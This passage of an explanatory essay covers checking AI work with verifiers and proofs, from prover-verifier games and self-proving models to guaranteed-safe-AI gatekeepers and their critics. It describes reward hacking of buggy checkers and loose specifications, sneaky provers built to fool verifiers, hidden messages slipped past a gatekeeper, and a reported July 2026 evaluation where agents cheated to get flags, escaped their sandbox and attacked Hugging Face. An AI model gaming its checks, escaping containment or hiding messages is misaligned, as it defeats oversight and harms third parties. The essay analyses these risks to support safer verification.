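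Kirchner and colleagues also wanted people to be able to check the solutions. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became more accurate but eventually almost unreadable. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution found them harder to judge than the original model's. After several rounds of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and considerably more accurate. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that the researchers call a "legibility tax".

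The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack it, for up to 8,000 training steps each. Verifiers trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round, while those with a hundredth resisted every attack after the initial round. A verifier as large as the prover, however, did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

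These results don't establish soundness. Freivalds's test catches a wrong matrix product at least half the time, whoever produced it, because the algebra covers every possible wrong answer. A learned verifier's error rate is measured only on solutions that someone has tried, and a stronger prover, or one trained for 9,000 steps, may find others that fool it. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover. They prove that an ideal version of the game has an equilibrium exactly when a perfect verifier exists, but training real models isn't guaranteed to reach it. Newer verifiers make fewer mistakes, but *Position* (2026), which argues for combining neural networks with exact checkers, says that even strong ones accept wrong answers too often to keep violations below 1%.

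The game also needed problems with known answers, to train the verifier and to reward the provers. For the contract claim, people would have to supply these answers by judging many similar disputes, and the verifier would learn to predict their judgements, including their mistakes.

Some later work has gone back to fixed checkers. Zhang and colleagues describe *self-proving models*, which Amit and colleagues published in 2025. Such a model learns to give an answer and then prove it correct to a hand-written verifier. The verifier is sound against every prover, and training affects only how often the model proves a correct answer. This restores the guarantee, but only for computations that already have an interactive proof.

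## What changes when a checker's verdict decides a model's reward or the use of its work?

Developers can use a fixed checker to train a model as well as to check its finished work. The usual loop has four steps:

1. The developers give the model a problem, such as a Lean theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The model writes an attempt.
3. The checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If the checker accepts, the training program adjusts the model's weights so that the model becomes more likely to write that attempt again. In the simplest version, a rejected attempt changes nothing.

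Nobody has to grade the attempts or supply a correct proof, but the model has to succeed sometimes to learn. Suppose it proves a theorem with probability p, and a single weight θ controls this probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average adjustment to θ per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.001 when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and zero when it never succeeds.

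Much of the recent training of reasoning models uses a checker's verdict as the reward. According to *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), this usually requires problems with known answers, or code with tests, so that a program can compute the reward. Comparing an attempt with a stored solution doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem can look entirely different. Lean can check either one, but running it adds to the cost of training.

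In early 2025, Ammann reported in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that models trained on a proof assistant's feedback had improved within a year from solving 26% of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, to solving 63%. Better base models and more attempts per problem probably contributed too. AI models have since written Lean proofs of much harder theorems, including Fermat's Last Theorem, so these scores now show only how fast the early gains came.

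### Models that prove their own answers

A high test score doesn't tell a user whether a particular answer is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, address this with the self-proving models mentioned earlier, which prove each answer to a fixed checker. They distinguish two averages over randomly chosen problems:

- *Correctness* is the probability that the model's answer is right.
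- *Verifiability* is the probability that the checker accepts the model's answer and proof.

If the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the probability that a model's answer is correct is at least the probability that the checker accepts it, minus s. The limit s holds for every problem and every prover, even one that has the checker's code and unlimited computing power.

Amit and colleagues tried this on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30, it is 6. The certificate is a pair of whole numbers, here −1 and 3, for which 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The checker confirms this equation and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. Wrong answers have no such certificate. For example, 12 fails because it doesn't divide 30, and 3 fails because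 84a + 30b is a multiple of 6 for any whole numbers a and b.

In *transcript learning*, the model imitates proofs that the checker has already accepted, so someone has to supply those proofs. For common divisors, Euclid's algorithm produces them quickly. For harder problems, Amit and colleagues suggest starting from the proof and working back to the problem. For example, the hard part of writing a Pratt certificate for a prime p is factoring p − 1. A developer can avoid this by choosing the factors first, multiplying them, adding 1, and keeping the result if it is prime. But the model may then learn patterns specific to the program that generated the problems.

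The other method, *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, is the four-step loop. It needs no supply of proofs, but it can't start from a model that never succeeds. Amit and colleagues therefore began with transcript learning and then switched to the loop. They tested each model on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
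| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the starting point of the reinforcement run as 40% or 48%, so the gain may have been larger than the table suggests. The run took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for each version of transcript learning. The worked steps were the intermediate results of Euclid's algorithm. Models trained on them also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than the training examples contained, so they had learned more than how to copy those steps.

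The model trained only on answers was right most often, but its user can't tell which two answers in a thousand are wrong. The model trained with worked steps got about 14 in a thousand wrong. Of every thousand answers it gave, 960 came with an accepted proof, and those must be right because this checker never accepts a wrong answer. The other 40 had no valid proof, though about 26 of them were right. The user can recompute those 40 by another method and end up with no errors.

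The model was small, with 6.3 million parameters, and worked on numbers up to 10,000. Each new kind of problem would require training a separate model. Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning leads to high verifiability, but only under assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy. They have no such theorem for the reinforcement loop. In their bound for transcript learning, the number of training examples grows with the square of the proof's length, so shorter proofs make both training and checking easier.

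Amit and colleagues point to a 2024 version of this training loop for full-scale language models, *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, which also penalizes a model for drifting too far from its starting point. Developers have since used it in fields as different as medicine and robotics, where the "verifier" may not have been proved sound.

### What the reward can't distinguish

Training reinforces every attempt the checker accepts, whether or not it is valid. Suppose a checker has a rare bug and accepts one invalid attempt in a thousand. On an easy theorem that the model proves 10% of the time, about 99% of the accepted attempts are valid, so the bug hardly matters. On a theorem that is too hard for the model, every accepted attempt is invalid and passes only because of the bug. In 10,000 attempts, about ten will pass, and training will make the model more likely to write all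 ten again. Training can therefore teach a model to exploit a bug that it first triggered by accident and that its developers don't know about.

A flawed specification has the same effect even if the checker has no bugs. In the division example from earlier, leaving out the condition r < y let a program pass with a valid proof by returning q = 0 and r = x. That program is shorter than the correct one and needs no loop invariant, so a model will probably come across it early. It earns the same reward as real division, and each success makes the model more likely to write it again.

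Developers who train on a checker's verdict need better specifications than people who use the checker once. A person who asks for a division program will notice if it returns 0 every time, but in training, a model may make thousands of attempts at each of a million problems, and nobody reads most of the results.

Test suites leave larger gaps than proofs, because a program that gives the right output only for the tested inputs earns full reward. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) points out that coding benchmarks based on tests have repeatedly needed strengthening. An advantage of tests is that a correct program passes them without any proof. With a proof checker, a correct program earns nothing if the model can't prove it correct, so training favors programs that are easy to verify, which may be worse programs, like the slow ones that AxDafny wrote.

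An AI judge leaves the largest gaps, because it can reward an argument for sounding right. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that a mathematical system that can't verify its own proofs "will optimize for persuasive mistakes".

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an evaluation that gave agents hacking tasks in an isolated environment. In such tasks, an agent shows success by submitting a *flag*, a hidden piece of text that it should be able to reach only by breaking into the target. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that most of the agents had obtained their flags by cheating. A flag is a certificate with poor soundness, since it shows that the agent has the text but not how the agent got it.

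The agents then escaped through a server that supplied software packages, and about 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In August, the evaluator METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. The agents clearly put a lot of effort into the scoring, but this happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't show how often training rewards such behaviour.

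### Closing the gaps before training

Developers can make the checker harder to fool by running it in isolation and comparing the proved statement with the original, as Lean's Comparator does. *Lean Eval*, a public benchmark, counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution. *FormalQualBench*, a set of theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam, also tells users to check every proof with Comparator. But its sample settings use a version from before the summer's kernel fixes and leave the second kernel off. These settings are probably good enough for comparing cooperative models, but risky for a reward that a model will try to earn millions of times.

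*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) emphasizes that the kernel gives certainty at only one point in a longer process. A problem is chosen and translated into Lean, and a model writes a proof, before the kernel checks anything. A loophole at any of these earlier stages can give a model a higher score than its ability warrants.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in theoretical computer science, screens each Lean statement for such loopholes before any prover works on it:

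1. A GPT-5.5 agent writes the Lean statement.
2. A separate run of GPT-5.5 translates the statement back into English without seeing the original.
3. One panel of AI reviewers compares this translation with the original problem.
4. Another panel reads the Lean code and looks for contradictory assumptions, trivial solutions and misleading default values.

Each panel has three copies of GPT-5.5 and three of Claude Opus 4.8, and at least two copies of each model must approve the statement. If either panel rejects it, the agent can revise it for up to five rounds.

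If each reviewer independently missed a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time, the panel would approve about 1% of statements with that flaw. An agent that submitted such a statement in all five rounds would have about a 5% chance of getting one approved. The real figure could be much higher, because copies of the same model tend to miss the same things. Revising a statement until the reviewers approve it also optimizes against a judge that has no soundness guarantee. Still, panel review is far better than relying on whether the statement compiles.

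Developers can mix statements they know to be false into the training problems and stop the run if the checker accepts a proof of one. During training, a false statement looks much like a true theorem that the model can't yet prove, but an accepted proof of a false statement always reveals a fault in the checker. This test can't catch a mistranslated statement that happens to be true and easy to prove.

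### Accepting work only with a proof

A checker's verdict can also decide whether anyone uses a model's work. If developers trained the model against the same checker, it may have learned to exploit the checker's gaps. A second checker not used in training provides better evidence that the work is correct.

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed applying proof-carrying code to very powerful AI. Hardware would run an AI program only if it came with a proof that it obeyed certain safety rules. Omohundro describes a simpler arrangement in a comment on Ammann's reply. The AI may perform any computation, but it must submit each solution with a proof that it meets the specification. A *gatekeeper* checks the proof and blocks the solution if the proof fails. For instance, a gatekeeper on a DNA synthesis machine might allow only sequences from a list approved by a biosafety board.

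Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the idea a more general form, with three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate that the outputs satisfy the specification, according to the world model.

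Suppose an AI controls the heating of a chemical tank that must stay below 100 degrees. Engineers install a simple backup controller and prove that it can keep the tank below that limit if it takes over below 95 degrees. The world model includes the assumption that the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees per step. Before each step, the gatekeeper checks whether two more steps could take the tank to 95 or above. At 88 degrees, the tank could reach at most 94, so the AI stays in control. At 91, it could reach 97, so the backup takes over.

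Nobody has to understand the AI's reasoning or predict the temperature exactly. Ammann recommends such designs because each proof covers only a short period. But if a faulty valve lets the temperature rise by 10 degrees in one step, the tank can go from 88 to 98 before the backup takes over. The proof is still valid for a model that no longer describes the tank. A monitor that compares the readings with the model would detect the difference, but perhaps too late.

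Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the term *scalable formal oversight* for a similar range of ideas, with more emphasis on software. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, Von Hippel gives the example of asking an AI for a calculator app together with a proof that the app has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour. Formal methods can also restrict what an agent may do while it runs, such as which files it may open. Von Hippel acknowledges that this won't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, and that proofs cost extra, which gives companies a reason to skip them.

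A solution that passes the gatekeeper could also contain a hidden message for another AI or for the person who reads it. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then send at most one bit of information, by answering or declining to answer. If it can choose among 1,024 acceptable solutions, it can send 10 bits. Uniqueness works well for some answers, such as the quotient and remainder in the division specification, which allows only one of each. But many programs compute them, so an AI that writes the program has much more room to hide something. Where uniqueness is impractical, Ammann suggests limiting the number of acceptable solutions, though even that seems hard for a large program.

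### Can anyone specify the physical world?

Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann answers, objects that a proof is about symbols, and its conclusion applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it. Engineers used formal methods to check part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The check covered the design, but not hardware faults such as a broken transistor, or the landing itself. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

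Dickson also argues that the most serious harms are the hardest to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one might have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one cell's life, and the researchers had chosen that cell for its simplicity. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and nobody could measure the state of each one to start the simulation. Misinformation may be even harder to model, since a true statement can mislead people when repeated out of context.

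Ammann replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it errs on the safe side. The limit of 3 degrees per step works even if nobody can predict the actual rise. For viruses, Ammann suggests modelling each pair of viral and human proteins in a tiny patch of cell membrane to check whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone, so there is no need to simulate a body.

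This is much easier than simulating a person, but Ammann concedes that it is still too hard. It would also reject useful gene therapies, which need to enter cells. And it covers only infection, while Dickson also worries about DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells. Omohundro's list of approved sequences avoids the biology by having experts decide what belongs on it. The proof then shows that the machine keeps to the list.

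Martinez Suñe says Dickson overstates what some supporters promise, because a safety specification can allow a small probability of harm instead of requiring a failure rate of zero. That makes the goal more realistic, but the probability comes from the world model. A proof that the risk is below one in a million is no use if the model leaves out the most likely kind of accident.

Dickson also objected that nobody can tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, and saw no way to check this for a chatbot on a company's server. That now looks too pessimistic, because attested hardware and succinct proofs can show which program or model produced an output. They can't show that a DNA synthesis machine has the parts its design specifies, so someone still has to inspect it.

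Dickson expected AI to be of little help with the modelling until it was too late. Proofs have since become much easier to produce, as Ammann and Omohundro had hoped. But Dickson's doubts were mainly about building the models and specifications, which still have to be built however easy the proofs are.

### Safety and provability

Kang and Kim compare the July attack with the hundreds of mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October. In both cases, an AI proposed candidates, a program tested them, and one success was enough. An attacker needs only one working input to show that someone can break out of a sandbox, just as a mathematician needs only one proof to show that a theorem is provable. Both are claims that there is something that passes a finite check, and logicians classify such claims as Σ₁.

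The defender wants to establish that no input works. If Viol(P, x, s) means that program P, run on input x for s steps, breaks the safety rule, then the two claims are:

Unsafe: ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s)

Safe: ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

The second kind of claim is Π₁, and no finite list of passed tests can establish it. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

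A better AI tester can't remove this limit. Suppose a tester tries a limited number of attacks on each program and calls the program safe if they all fail. Kang and Kim prove that it will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs, however well it chooses the attacks. If it wrongly cleared only finitely many, adding a list of those programs would make it always right, which Turing's halting theorem rules out. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state, but a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

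The argument shows why testing isn't enough, but it doesn't show that safety is harder to prove than mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is also a claim about infinitely many cases, and a finite proof covers them all. A safety proof can also do this by using an invariant, as in the division program. Kang and Kim agree and recommend designing systems that contain agents so that people can prove them safe before deployment. Omohundro answers objections based on the halting problem by pointing out that engineers can choose to write programs they can verify.

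Proofs in mathematics and security both require a sound checker, a consistent theory and the right definitions. The more important difference, in Kang and Kim's account, is that a safety proof also requires that the deployed system can do nothing that the proof's model of it leaves out. In July, the tests treated the package server as a way to download software, but agents could also make it send requests to other machines. A proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. Dickson's objection therefore applies to purely digital systems too, although engineers can describe a server much more completely than a human body.

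### Where the two sides part

The critics accept formal verification for some uses. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. Dickson wants more verification of the code that runs power plants and water systems. Ammann doesn't think the approach can make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended to specify, but sees better prospects in electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists already understand well. So there is little dispute about proofs in mathematics, or about software with a clear specification.

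They disagree about how far beyond this the method can go. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, finds it laughable that anyone expects to build world models that are both safe and informative enough to be useful. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds also accuses supporters of talking about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether the method is feasible, then saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they explain why the method matters.

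Ammann wants to contain AI systems that could manipulate people, but nobody has a cautious mathematical model of human psychology like the limit on the tank's temperature. A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by letting through only answers with a proof, though another commenter asked how much economically valuable work that would leave. Hatfield-Dodds considers a strict version of the proposal uncompetitive because companies that accept unproved work could do more.

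Ammann argues, more modestly than the word "guaranteed" suggests, that the approach deserves serious investment as one of several, and that verified infrastructure would reduce the damage a hostile AI could do even if nobody verified the AI itself. That seems right for software, where proofs already take little effort to produce. For physical systems, Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration instead of more papers. A supporter replied in early 2025 that the British research agency ARIA and others were funding projects that should provide a test.
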